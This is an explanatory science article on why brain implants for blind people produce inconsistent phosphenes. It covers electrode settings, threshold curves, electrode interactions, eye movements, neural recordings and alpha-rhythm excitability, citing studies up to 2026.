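# Why brain implants for the blind produced inconsistent phosphenes, and how a 2026 study used AI to adjust for it

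## Phosphenes and the electrodes that produce them

A phosphene is a spot, flash or simple shape of light that a person sees without light entering the eye. Electrical pulses to the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes, produce phosphenes even in people whose eyes or optic nerves have stopped working. Neurosurgeons discovered the effect while probing the brains of awake patients (Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues, 2021, *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*). Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to build an implant that uses it, called a cortical visual prosthesis. A camera films the scene, a computer reduces the picture to a few dots, and electrodes in the cortex produce a phosphene for each dot.

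As of late 2026, these implants are used only in small feasibility trials. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, count six people with the American Orion device and four in the Spanish CORTIVIS project. A third person has now received the ICVP, a wireless implant from Illinois, according to Laws (2026) in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*. The implants provide only crude vision, which the ICVP team compares to looking through the holes of a colander, and they do not replace a cane or a guide dog.

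It is also inconsistent. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, worked for six months with a 57-year-old woman who had had no light perception for 16 years. In one test they sent ten identical bursts of pulses through a single electrode, one every two seconds, at 78 microamps (μA, millionths of an ampere). She saw nothing on the first six and a phosphene on each of the last four, although the settings had stayed the same throughout. The electrode could also record the neurons around it, and they fired more after stimulation whether or not she saw anything. In sequences like this one, Beauchamp and colleagues point out, the early trials raised the firing only a little and the later ones raised it more. (A trial is one delivery of stimulation, with the recording and the report that go with it.)

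### A map with an uneven scale

The primary visual cortex, or V1, contains a map of the visual field. Neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and each hemisphere maps the opposite half of the scene. Each neuron has a receptive field, the small region of the scene in which light changes its firing. Current from an electrode makes the neurons near its tip fire, much as light in their receptive fields would, and the person sees light in that part of the visual field. Fernández and colleagues put their electrodes in the right hemisphere, near the border between V1 and V2. All the woman's phosphenes appeared to the left of centre, in roughly the area predicted from the anatomy of her cortex.

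The map gives far more cortex to the centre of gaze than to the edges. Van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues (2024), in *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*, use this formula for the magnification M, in millimetres of cortex per degree of visual angle:

M = k(b − a) / ((r + a)(r + b))

Here r is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and k = 17.3, a = 0.75 and b = 120 are constants from a fit to human data. One degree from the centre, a degree of the scene takes up 9.7 mm of cortex, and ten degrees out it takes up 1.5 mm. An active patch of cortex of a given size therefore produces a larger phosphene further from the centre. Van der Grinten and colleagues estimate the width of the active patch as 2√(I/K), where I is the current and K is 675 μA per square millimetre, so 100 μA activates a patch about 0.77 mm wide. Dividing this width by M gives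 a phosphene 0.08 degrees across at one degree from the centre and 0.5 degrees at ten.

The smaller of those figures is probably too small. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (Fine and Boynton, 2024) models each phosphene by combining the receptive fields of the stimulated neurons. It puts the long axis of a receptive field at about 0.24 degrees at one degree from the centre. A phosphene cannot be much smaller than those receptive fields, however small the electrode. Fine and Boynton conclude that stimulating a patch less than half a millimetre in radius may do little to sharpen the phosphene and may make it harder to interpret.

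### The Utah array and its settings

The woman's implant was a Utah array, a ten-by-ten grid of silicon needles on a base 4 mm square. The needles are 1.5 mm long and 0.4 mm apart, and 96 of hers worked as electrodes. They penetrate the cortex, whereas the Orion's electrodes lie on its surface, 3 mm apart. Because the needles are closer to the neurons, they need tens of microamps of current, while surface electrodes need milliamps. They can also pick up the electrical spikes of individual neurons, so the same device can stimulate the cortex and record its response.

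An experimenter chooses which electrodes to drive, then sets the current, the width of each pulse, the pulse rate, and the duration of the whole burst, or train, on each one. Each pulse has a negative phase and a positive phase, so that no net charge builds up in the tissue. After a series of tests, Fernández and colleagues settled on trains of 50 pulses at 300 per second, lasting 166 milliseconds, with 170 microseconds for each phase. From then on they mostly varied the current.

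Raising the current makes more neurons fire. Fine and Boynton explain that a single neuron almost always fires just once per pulse, so extra current has little effect on a cell that is already firing. The extra current activates less excitable cells close to the tip and cells farther away. In the Spanish study, phosphenes grew brighter with current, up to about 90 μA. The size of the phosphenes from a given electrode did not change significantly, although studies with surface electrodes have found that more current produces larger phosphenes.

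Pulse width matters because a neuron's membrane leaks. If charge arrives slowly, some drains away before the cell can fire, so a longer pulse can work at a lower current but wastes more charge. Fernández and colleagues found no significant difference in the charge needed with phases of 100 and 170 microseconds, but phases of 400 and 800 microseconds needed significantly more. A higher pulse rate or a longer train gives the cortex more pulses to add up, with diminishing returns. It is less clear where the benefit levels off. The Spanish team chose 300 pulses per second because it needed relatively little charge per phase, whereas Fine and Boynton's model, which draws mostly on surface electrodes, predicts little benefit above 64. The three datasets behind that part of their model also differ in how steeply the threshold falls as the rate rises.

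Van der Grinten and colleagues put most of this into one expression for the effective current:

I_eff = (I − I₀ − B) × w × f

The pulse width is w, the pulse rate is f, and I₀ is the current lost to leakage, 23.9 μA in their fit to the Spanish data. B is a penalty for recent stimulation and is zero in rested cortex. Doubling the rate doubles the effective current, but doubling the current from 60 to 120 μA multiplies the effective current by about 2.7, because the leakage is subtracted first. Everything in the expression except B is a setting or a constant, so in this model rested cortex responds to the same settings in the same way every time.

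### What a threshold is

With the other settings fixed, the chance of seeing a phosphene climbs with the current along an S-shaped curve. A common way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(I − θ)/s))

where p is the probability that the person reports a phosphene, I is the current, and exp is the exponential function. The threshold θ is the current at which p is exactly one half. The spread s says how gradual the climb is. Suppose that θ is 60 μA. If s is 5, a current of 70 μA produces a phosphene on 88% of trials; if s is 15, the same current manages only 66%, and it takes 90 μA to reach 88%. With s close to zero the curve would be a step, nothing below 60 μA and a phosphene every time above it.

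Fernández and colleagues fitted a slightly different S-shaped function, the Weibull, and also took the 50% point as the threshold. They tested currents in random order, with ten responses at each, and mixed in sham trials with no current to catch false reports. For these tests they drove four neighbouring electrodes together to make the responses less variable. Running that many trials on every electrode would take far too long, so for routine checks they used a quicker search that covered all 96 electrodes in 20 to 30 minutes. They doubled the current until the woman saw something, then narrowed in on the threshold by repeatedly halving the gap. This method finds the threshold but gives almost no information about the spread.

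The spread could have two different causes. The threshold may be fixed, with chance deciding whether each trial produces a phosphene. Or the threshold itself may move, from 50 μA at one moment to 75 μA at another, so that pooling the trials gives one shallow curve. The order of the trials can help distinguish the two. In the ten-burst test, all four phosphenes came at the end, which would be just one of 210 equally likely arrangements if the odds were constant and the trials independent. Fernández and colleagues chose that sequence as an illustration, so it isn't a representative sample, but it looks more like a moving threshold. The distinction matters because a moving threshold might follow something that an electrode can record, which would make it possible to correct for, unlike chance variation.

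### One electrode, one pixel

Early designs did not account for any of this. They were based on the assumption that phosphenes would combine "like pixels on a video screen", as *Visual cortical prosthetics* (Yoshor, 2020) puts it. Each electrode would have its own place in the visual field and its own working current. Once someone had measured both, a computer could use those values to draw pictures.

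There were good reasons to expect this to work. The map in V1 is orderly, and V1 is large, with so much of its area used for central vision that many electrodes seemed likely to provide fine detail. The 2019 review *Eye Movement Compensation and Spatial Updating in Visual Prosthetics* notes that most diseases that cause blindness leave the cortex working. Single phosphenes can also be steady. Zhou and colleagues describe a person, blind for eight years, who received surface electrodes as a forerunner of the Orion trial. Over 19 months, each contact produced highly consistent phosphenes within and between sessions, with only minor changes in position and size. Given that consistency, a stored table of settings seemed a sensible plan.

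Phosphene positions are less orderly at a fine scale. When Fernández's team stimulated the electrodes along one column of the array, one at a time, the phosphenes did not line up in the visual field. Beauchamp and colleagues do not think that current spread or the known layout of the cortex can explain this. They suggest that the current may excite passing nerve fibres that lead elsewhere, and that a blind person, who cannot fix their gaze on a point, may struggle to report exactly where a phosphene was. A more accurate table of electrodes and phosphene positions could correct for misplaced phosphenes if they stayed in the same places, but no table can correct for a phosphene that appears on one trial and not on the next.

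Stimulation from a stored table is open-loop, meaning that the settings don't respond to what the brain is doing. Most visual implants still work this way, according to UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* (2026). The 2026 review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes a trial in which researchers tuned the settings according to what three blind volunteers said they saw. Between such calibrations, however, the implant delivers the same pulses whatever state the cortex is in.

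In closed-loop stimulation, the settings depend on recorded brain activity. Beauchamp and colleagues suggested in 2021 that cortical implants might need it because the woman's neurons had responded so variably. It requires electrodes that record as well as stimulate, but in a typical session only about a third of her 96 electrodes picked up neuronal activity. It also requires a way to choose settings from a recording. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* (Moure, Granley, Grani and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks for this.

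### Seconds, hours and months

Whether a closed loop is worthwhile depends on how fast the responses change. In the ten-burst test, they changed from trial to trial within seconds, so a response may change again before anyone can recalibrate. A correction, if one is possible, has to use a measurement taken just before the pulse.

Phosphenes can change within a session over minutes or hours, and one likely cause is the stimulation itself. Van der Grinten and colleagues based the penalty B in their formula on a 1996 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, in which a phosphene dimmed as the same train was repeated every four seconds. The fitted penalty fades with a time constant of about 33 minutes, so more than a third of it remains after half an hour of rest. The effect may not be general, because Fernández and colleagues gave 30 trains, also four seconds apart and at twice the threshold current,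 and found no significant change in brightness or size on the five electrodes they tested. An implant could allow for such fatigue where it occurs without recording from the brain, because it already has a log of its own pulses.

Thresholds also drift over days and months. The woman's average rose 24%, from 64.8 to 80.4 μA, over the last four months of the study. The paper's figure of 19.4% is the same difference as a share of the final value. Drift this slow is the easiest to manage, since an occasional half-hour search will catch it. It can still mislead an experimenter who pools results from different weeks, because a rising threshold makes the pooled curve shallower, just as second-to-second changes in the cortex would.

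## How phosphenes varied in people with implants

*The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* (Stephan, Troyk and colleagues, 2025) counts 40 people with implants in the visual cortex. Only a few of them took part in the tests most relevant to consistency. In those people, an electrode usually produced its phosphene in about the same place for months, and at currents well above threshold it did so on roughly 95% of trials. At currents nearer the threshold, phosphenes appeared on some trials but not others.

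### The first implants

Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported on a cortical implant in 1968, and William Dobelle's group reported on one in 1974. Both teams placed electrodes on the surface of the cortex. According to the review *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness*, Brindley implanted three prototype arrays, and each produced many phosphenes. Dobelle's design ran a connector through the skin, and later reports describe system failures, infections and seizures.

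In 1976 Dobelle's group tested whether a blind volunteer could read braille through the implant. According to *Reading Visual Braille with a Retinal Prosthesis*, they chose six electrodes whose phosphenes formed the six dots of a braille cell and presented random letters for half a second each. The volunteer named 73 to 85% of them correctly, depending on the version of the test. The phosphenes' positions were "scrambled" relative to those of the electrodes on the array, which covered several centimetres of folded cortex. This did not interfere with the test because the phosphenes stayed in place between letters, so the experimenters could assign each dot to whichever electrode produced a phosphene in the right position.

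Occasional missing phosphenes could explain all the wrong answers, but so could misreading, and a score for whole letters doesn't distinguish between them. A braille letter has about three dots on average. If each phosphene had appeared on 95% of trials, independently of the others, all three would have appeared 86% of the time. At 90% each, all three would have appeared 73% of the time.

In the 1990s a team at the US National Institutes of Health implanted 38 fine electrodes into a blind volunteer's cortex. The volunteer described some stable phosphenes and some very strange ones. Stephan and colleagues write that after the team stopped stimulating one electrode, the volunteer kept seeing a grey-white spot the size of an air-gun pellet. It brightened, grew and flickered in colours until it covered the opposite side of the visual field for several minutes. This was a focal seizure, which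 is confined to part of the brain. The same thing happened when the team tried the electrode again weeks later, which shows that even a bizarre percept can be repeatable.

### Six months with one woman

Fernández and colleagues generally tested their participant every weekday for six months, for a total of about 540 hours of stimulation. She saw phosphenes from 88 of the 96 electrodes. The average threshold was 66.8 ± 36.5 μA, and individual thresholds ranged from 7 to 128 μA, the highest current the team tried. The standard deviation of 36.5 μA measures how much thresholds differed between electrodes, not how much any one electrode's threshold changed from trial to trial. Differences between electrodes are easy to handle, because a table can store a separate current for each.

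A test of whether she could tell real stimulation from none is a better guide to consistency. Over four days, the team delivered 1,000 pulse trains above threshold through various electrodes and mixed in 500 sham trials. The same tone signaled real and sham trials. She reported a phosphene on 947 of the real trials and 23 of the sham trials.

Even when the team chose currents that should have produced visible phosphenes, the participant reported nothing for about one pulse train in twenty. That is a good result for a single phosphene but less good for a picture. If the misses were independent, a picture made of 20 phosphenes would be complete only about a third of the time. If the misses came together because the whole cortex was less responsive at some moments, more pictures would be complete, but a few would lose most of their phosphenes.

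The team also mapped where the phosphenes appeared. In 18 sessions, the participant marked the position of each one on a drawing tablet. A small post that she could feel at the tablet's centre represented the centre of her visual field. One figure in the paper shows that phosphenes from the same four electrodes changed position across five trials. The shifts were always smaller than half a degree and depended partly on where her eyes were pointing.

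Half a degree is about the width of the full moon. By van der Grinten's magnification formula, that much of the scene takes up about 3 mm of cortex at two degrees from the centre of gaze, and the woman's whole grid of electrodes was only 3.6 mm across. Neighbouring electrodes should produce phosphenes about 0.07 degrees apart there. Since 100 μA activates a patch less than a millimetre wide, a shift close to half a degree probably doesn't come from the current reaching different neurons. Her gaze and her pointing are more likely sources.

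### How a stable implant can give inconsistent phosphenes

In the abstract of the same paper, Fernández and colleagues write that "the stimulation parameters remained stable over time." They base this mainly on averages taken over months: the average threshold, the electrical properties of the electrodes and the quality of the recordings. Responses still varied over a much shorter period in the test of ten identical bursts, which went through one electrode in about 20 seconds and produced four phosphenes and six blanks.

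An average over many electrodes can stay level while each electrode varies a good deal. Suppose that each measured threshold wanders by 15 μA from one session to the next, independently of the others. The average over 88 electrodes then wanders by only

15 / √88 ≈ 1.6 μA

and a graph of it would look nearly flat. If all the thresholds rose and fell together, averaging over electrodes would not hide the change. But measuring all of them took 20 to 30 minutes, so rises and falls that last a few seconds would mostly cancel out over the session.

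The stability is still encouraging because it suggests that six months of stimulation did not wear out the electrodes or damage the neurons near them.

### Why phosphenes do not simply add up

An implant has to produce several phosphenes together to draw a picture, but two electrodes often produce only one. Fernández and colleagues stimulated 50 pairs of electrodes, ten times each, and the woman saw two phosphenes on 23.6% of trials. On the others she saw a single phosphene, about 1.9 times as large as the one from either electrode alone. In another test with 36 pairs, the phosphenes looked larger and more elongated when the electrodes were farther apart.

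Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues (2022) studied these combinations more systematically in *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex*. Their participants were sighted people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical monitoring. Sighted people can fix their gaze on a cross and draw what they see on a touchscreen, which makes their reports easier to compare. The team set each current about 20% above threshold, a level at which a single electrode produced an easily visible phosphene every time. Of 232 pairs of electrodes, 156 produced two phosphenes, 74 produced one, and 2 produced three. The electrodes generally had to be at least 4 mm apart to produce two phosphenes.

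Their explanation is that activity spreads outwards from each electrode and the two patches merge. They model the activity around an electrode as a bell curve and add the curves together. Along the line joining two equally strong electrodes a distance d apart, the total is

A(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) + exp(−(x − d)²/2σ²)

where x is the position along the line and σ is the width of each curve. This sum has a single peak when d is 2σ or less and two peaks when d is larger. Bosking and colleagues define the diameter of an active patch as 4.292σ, the span over which activity stays above a tenth of its maximum, and they estimate diameters of 2 to 6 mm. For a 6 mm patch, two peaks first appear when the electrodes are 2.8 mm apart. At 4 mm the activity midway between them is still about 70% as strong as at the peaks, so it makes sense that people begin to see two phosphenes at around that distance.

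Overlap of this kind can't fully explain the blind woman's merged phosphenes, because some of her electrode pairs were up to 3.6 mm apart and each electrode activated a much smaller patch of cortex. But separate patches can still produce phosphenes that touch, because 3.6 mm of cortex covers only about 0.6 degrees of the scene at two degrees from the centre of gaze, and receptive fields there are at least a quarter of a degree long. When the team delayed the second pulse train by more than 250 milliseconds, she saw two distinct phosphenes 90% of the time, even from adjacent electrodes.

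Stimulating several electrodes together also reduces the current each one needs to produce a phosphene. Her average threshold fell from 66.8 μA with one electrode to 48.0 μA per electrode with four adjacent ones, although the total current was nearly three times as high. The threshold fell because activity that is too weak to produce a phosphene at one electrode can add to activity from its neighbours.

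Some effects in Bosking's study do not fit the overlap model. In nine pairs, with electrodes 13.5 mm apart on average, people saw only one phosphene, close to where one of the two electrodes should have produced it. The team suggests that one phosphene may have been much brighter than the other, or that people did not spread their attention evenly. In 35 pairs from one participant, both phosphenes appeared, but they were 7.8 degrees apart instead of 5.5, and 2.5 degrees across instead of 3.6. Signals between distant parts of the visual cortex could cause this, as could the way later brain areas interpret the activity. That participant drew most combinations only once and may also have tended to draw both phosphenes in a pair at a similar size.

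Combinations of electrodes can produce surprising but consistent percepts. Fernández and colleagues once stimulated a group of four electrodes and a separate group of three, and the woman unexpectedly saw a capital L. In later tests she could reliably tell an L from several other letters. Within a session, the same pair of electrodes also fairly consistently produced either one phosphene or two. A computer could learn interactions like these because the same electrodes and settings produce the same percept. Variability, by contrast, means that the percept changes even though the electrodes and settings stay the same.

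Learning every interaction from people's reports would take a great deal of testing. A 96-electrode array has 4,560 possible pairs and 142,880 possible groups of three, even with only one current per electrode. Researchers would need a model that predicts untested combinations from tested ones, and the 2026 review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* still lists the rules for combining electrodes among the field's limitations. Researchers can also avoid stimulating electrodes simultaneously. In *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* (2020), Daniel Yoshor, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated surface electrodes in rapid sequence to trace letters. They worked with three sighted and two blind people, according to Live Science's *Blind people could 'see' letters that scientists drew on their brains*. Tracing takes time, so it's a poor way to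 show anything that moves.

### Other causes, from seconds to months

Eye movements can change the position of a phosphene within seconds or less. The map in V1 is tied to the retina, so a phosphene has a fixed position relative to the direction of gaze, and it moves when the eyes do. The place a person points to is therefore the sum of three quantities:

reported position = position relative to gaze + direction of gaze + pointing error

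Fernández and colleagues used an eye tracker to confirm that the woman's phosphenes moved with her eyes. They then asked her to put a finger on the post before each trial and concentrate on looking straight ahead, but she could not see whether she was doing so.

If gaze is the main problem, phosphenes that appear together should all shift by the same amount, keeping their pattern the same. Bosking and colleagues found something close to this when they stimulated 37 groups of three electrodes, most of them several times. The pattern usually moved by 0 to 2 degrees between trials, and occasionally by 3 to 5. It also grew or shrank, and it rotated, usually by less than 10 degrees but sometimes by as much as 45. After the team corrected for these changes, the patterns from different trials looked very similar.

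The correction itself produces part of that similarity. Three phosphenes have six coordinates, and the correction adjusts four quantities on each trial: two for position, one for rotation and one for size, so even random dots would match better afterwards. Correcting for position alone reduced the scatter significantly, as expected if eye movements caused some of it. Eye movements don't explain the changes in size, and Bosking and colleagues attribute the rotations to small differences in how people judged which way was upright, a problem they expect to be larger in blind people. Looking in a different direction also moves a phosphene without removing it, so eye movements can't explain the six blanks in the ten-burst test.

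Recent stimulation can also change the response, over seconds to perhaps an hour. The best-known effect is fading, which van der Grinten and colleagues built into their model but Fernández and colleagues did not find in 30 successive trains. Fading would make the first phosphenes in a sequence the strongest, but in the ten-burst test the first six bursts produced no phosphenes and the last four did. Each burst may instead have made the neurons a little easier to excite. Eduardo Fernández says in Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality* that stimulated neurons "can become more sensitive or fatigued." One sequence isn't enough to tell whether this happened. Researchers would have to repeat the test many times, with different gaps, and see whether the phosphenes kept arriving late.

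Phosphenes can persist after strong stimulation ends. Stephan and colleagues studied two blind men, one with 400 electrodes and the other with 512, and sometimes stimulated through several small arrays at once for several seconds. One man kept seeing phosphenes for up to 14 seconds after the pulses stopped, although the electrical activity recorded from his scalp returned to normal immediately. The team also recorded seven after-discharges, bursts of abnormal activity that continued without further stimulation. These usually lasted 2 to 3 seconds but sometimes went on for minutes. If trials are only two or four seconds apart, a person might mistake a lingering phosphene for a new one. This is less of a concern with brief pulse trains through a single electrode.

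Many blind people see phosphenes without any stimulation. The woman in the Spanish study had seen flashes and lines since losing her sight, and surgery made them more frequent for a while. In the first days after surgery, she saw a spontaneous phosphene every 5 to 10 seconds. At that rate, between about a fifth and a third of two-second intervals would contain one by chance. After six weeks they came every 30 to 60 seconds, and after twelve weeks only very occasionally. At first she found it very hard to tell them from phosphenes produced by the electrodes, and she needed two months of almost daily work to do so reliably. Recordings didn't help, because the neurons near the electrodes did not fire more when a spontaneous phosphene appeared.

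By the time the team measured her responses to different settings, she was reporting a phosphene on only 4.6% of sham trials. At that rate, four false reports in a row would happen about four times in a million, so spontaneous phosphenes are unlikely to explain the four she reported in the ten-burst test. They are a bigger concern for results from the first weeks after surgery.

A person's judgement can also vary from trial to trial. When Fernández and colleagues searched for thresholds, they told the woman to count only clear phosphenes. With currents below 5 μA, she often noticed a dim "change of intensity" that she struggled to locate, so she had to decide how clear a phosphene had to be to count. She might report a borderline phosphene on one trial and not on the next, even if it looked the same both times. Sham trials can't show how often a person sees something faint and decides not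 to mention it. If her standard changed between trials, that could have contributed to the result of the ten-burst test.

Practice changes people's reports of phosphenes over days and weeks. The woman learned to distinguish a small "o" from a capital "O" with 90 to 95% accuracy after 70 trials, and she made no mistakes in the last sessions. The electrodes for each letter stayed the same throughout. She may have become better at recognising percepts that had not changed, so her improvement does not necessarily mean that the phosphenes had become steadier.

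The electrodes and the surrounding tissue change over days to months. The average impedance of her electrodes, their opposition to current, rose by 20% in the first week and then gradually returned to its starting value. This probably had little direct effect on her phosphenes, because the stimulator adjusted its voltage to keep the current fixed. Scar tissue between an electrode and the neurons would matter more, since the same current would excite fewer cells, but the surgeons found very little scarring when they removed the array. After three months the team had to replace loose screws that held the external connector to her skull, but nobody has linked this to a change in her phosphenes.

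The cortex can reorganise over weeks and months. Zhou and colleagues describe a later analysis of the woman's recordings, in which high-frequency activity gradually declined and the signals at different electrodes became less synchronised. They consider this more consistent with the cortex adapting than with the device failing. *The unexpected sight* reports a much larger and faster change in a blind man, who began to see lights and movement two days after surgery, during the first tests of stimulation, and could correctly describe the position of a researcher's arms. Slow changes seem to leave the positions of phosphenes mostly intact. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* cites human and animal studies in which positions were consistent across sessions.

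Scarring and reorganisation are too slow to make a phosphene appear within 20 seconds, but sensitisation by the earlier bursts could do so, as could a moment-to-moment change in the cortex's ongoing activity.

### Predicting percepts from recorded activity

If part of the inconsistency arises in the cortex near the electrodes, recordings from there should match what people report. In 2021, Fernández and colleagues found only a loose match. When stimulation increased firing around the electrodes, the woman reported a phosphene 74.7% of the time. When the researchers stimulated several electrodes together, firing fell at all of them on 16% of trials, yet in several of these cases she still saw something faint. The size of the change in firing may be more informative than whether it rises or falls.

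For *Neural correlates of phosphene perception in blind individuals* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Fabrizio Grani, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues at Miguel Hernández University of Elche implanted an array of 100 electrodes in each of two blind volunteers and measured the amount of neural activity. They stimulated one electrode, or a small cluster, and recorded from the electrodes around it. The pulses also show up in the recordings, so the team had to remove them before it could see how the neurons had responded.

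Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh describes the three main results in Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025). In both volunteers, neurons were more active after trials on which the person saw a phosphene. In one volunteer, phosphenes looked brighter when the pulses came faster or the train of pulses lasted longer, and the recorded activity was related to the brightness. Both volunteers began to see two flashes in succession when the trains were around 300 milliseconds apart, and the activity was correlated with whether they reported one or two.

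In the abstract, Grani and colleagues conclude that subjective experience "can be accurately predicted from the recorded neural activity." That is a strong claim to base on two people, especially as the brightness result comes from only one of them. Activity could also predict brightness without explaining why phosphenes were inconsistent. A longer train of pulses makes neurons fire more and makes the phosphene brighter, so activity and brightness would rise together even if the recording added no information beyond the settings. The same applies to detection if the current varied between trials. To explain inconsistency, activity has to predict what people report when the settings stay the same, or at least predict it better than the settings do. The settings did stay the same in the ten-burst test, but Fernández and colleagues present it as a case in which firing increased without always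 producing a phosphene. For the participant in the 2026 study, UCSB reports that recorded activity predicted percepts better than the settings did.

The most immediate use for the result is calibration. Stephan and colleagues measured thresholds for 2,030 combinations of electrode and settings, some up to 55 times, and each measurement required a blind volunteer to listen for a tone or cue and report what he saw.

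A device that recorded the neurons' responses could do much of this calibration by itself. John Pezaris of Massachusetts General Hospital, who has no ties to the Spanish group, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study appears to solve the problem of finding the right current for each electrode. Chen adds that the approach could help keep currents as low as possible, which reduces the risk of seizures. Chris Klink of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience cautions that automatic calibration would still produce a great many phosphenes, which the person would have to sit through.

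According to the university's announcement, as carried by Neuroscience News, the system reads neuronal responses and adapts to them in real time. In the abstract, the team reports only that activity predicts percepts, and describes control as a potential use. A prediction based on the response to a pulse also comes too late to adjust that pulse. An implant could detect that a phosphene had probably failed and try again with more current, but the scene and the cortex may have changed by then.

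## How ongoing brain activity changes the response to the same pulse

Even without stimulation, the neurons around an electrode fire from time to time, and their voltages drift up and down between spikes. The cortex is therefore never in quite the same state for two identical pulses. If this affects phosphenes, activity recorded just before a pulse should help predict whether the person will see one. Most tests of this idea have used magnetic pulses in sighted people, but one used electrical pulses in a patient whose individual neurons the researchers could record.

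### From pulse to phosphene

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane rises to a certain level. Other neurons constantly push that voltage up through excitatory connections and down through inhibitory ones. If a pulse raises the voltage of nearby neurons by 8 millivolts, a neuron 5 millivolts short of firing will fire, and one 12 millivolts short will not. A tenth of a second later, their voltages may have changed so that the same pulse would fire only the second neuron.

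Neighbouring neurons share many of their inputs, so they tend to drift together. When inhibition strengthens across a patch of cortex, most of the neurons in it move further from firing, and the same pulse activates fewer of them. If the neurons drifted independently, their differences would mostly cancel out, and a pulse would make about the same number fire each time.

This inhibition may come and go in a rhythm. Fakche, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *α Phase-Amplitude Tradeoffs Predict Visual Perception*, test a theory called pulsed inhibition, in which each cycle of the alpha rhythm brings one burst of inhibition. Alpha runs at about 10 cycles per second and is the most prominent rhythm in recordings from the back of the head. In this theory, strong alpha inhibits the cortex deeply and leaves only a short gap in each cycle when it responds well, while weak alpha leaves it responsive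 for most of the cycle. Phosphenes should therefore be easier to produce when alpha is weak, and the phase, or point in the cycle, should matter most when alpha is strong. Fakche and colleagues cite macaque recordings in which neurons fired more when alpha was weak, and also at the low point of each cycle.

A pulse makes some neurons fire directly, and their signals then affect other neurons. *Neural population dynamics of direct electrical stimulation of neocortex*, a 2025 study in mice, recorded this response with three Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts lined with recording sites, placed around a stimulating electrode in the visual cortex. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the region with a measurable electrical response fired directly, but at higher currents, stimulation changed the activity of more than half of the neurons. Most of these must have responded to signals from other neurons,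 and some were closer to firing than others when those signals arrived. The state of the cortex can therefore alter the response at every step as it spreads.

A pulse also triggers inhibition. In the mice, the directly activated neurons closest to the electrode included fast-spiking interneurons, which are mainly inhibitory. Huang, Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Single pulse electrical stimulation in white matter modulates iEEG visual responses*, saw a similar effect on a larger scale in two young men with epilepsy. They sent single pulses into nerve fibres leading to the visual cortex, where activity briefly rose and then fell below its usual level. An implant delivers pulses in trains, and at 300 per second a new one arrives every 3.3 milliseconds. Each pulse after the first reaches a cortex that earlier pulses have changed, so a small difference at the start of a train could grow or shrink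 by the end.

### A drifting threshold

In an example with invented numbers, an electrode always delivers 70 μA, and the spread of its threshold curve is 5 μA. When the cortex is in its most responsive state, the threshold is 60 μA and the chance of a phosphene is 88%. The chance falls to 50% in a middle state, where the threshold is 70 μA, and to 12% in the least responsive state, where it is 80 μA.

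If the three states are equally common, the person will see a phosphene on half of the trials. An experimenter who can't measure the state will conclude that the threshold is 70 μA and that the variation between trials is random. The curve will also look too shallow. At 80 μA, a steady threshold of 70 μA would give a phosphene on 88% of trials, but the average over the three states is 79%, so the experimenter would estimate a spread of about 7.6 μA.

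The same formula gives the chance of a phosphene at other currents:

| Current | Threshold 60 μA | Threshold 70 μA | Threshold 80 μA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 μA | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 70 μA | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 90 μA | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| 100 μA | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

The state makes a difference of 76 percentage points at 70 μA and less than 2 at 100 μA. The reason is the S shape of the curve, which is steepest in the middle. For a small change in the threshold θ, the chance p changes at the rate

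dp/dθ = −p(1 − p)/s

where s is the spread. When p is 50%, each extra microamp on the threshold costs 5 percentage points. When p is 95%, it costs about 1. The same array could therefore produce phosphenes very reliably at generous currents and erratically at currents near the threshold, as it did in the Spanish participant.

A constant 100 μA would exceed the threshold in every state in the table, but by van der Grinten's formula, the active area of cortex is proportional to the current, so it would activate 43% more cortex than 70 μA. Larger patches are more likely to merge with their neighbours, and extra current on dozens of electrodes adds to the risk of a seizure. The phosphenes might still vary in brightness, because the current would be 40 μA above the threshold in the most responsive state and only 20 μA above in the least responsive.

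If an implant could measure the state, it could deliver 80, 90 or 100 μA as needed and produce a phosphene 98% of the time in all three states. This would reduce the current by only a tenth on average. The bigger advantage is that every pulse would have the same 20 μA margin, which should make the phosphenes' brightness steadier.

More current may not make very brief stimulation easier to detect. The mice detected single pulses only weakly, and they did no better as the current rose.

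### Alpha strength and magnetic pulses

Researchers can test these ideas without surgery by using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which drives a current through the cortex underneath. Over the back of the head, this can produce a phosphene. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's rhythms at the same time, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Experimenters usually set the pulse to a strength that produces a phosphene about half the time, because the state of the cortex should make the most difference at that strength.

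Romei, Brodbeck and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Fluctuations in Posterior α-Band EEG Activity Reflect Variability in Excitability*, gave identical pulses to blindfolded volunteers. The volunteers reliably saw a phosphene when alpha was weak just before a pulse, but not when it was strong. These changes in alpha were confined to particular areas and took less than a second. Romei (2008) reports in *Resting electroencephalogram alpha-power over posterior sites indexes baseline visual cortex excitability* that the strength of a person's alpha at rest also correlated with the strength of the pulse they needed to see a phosphene.

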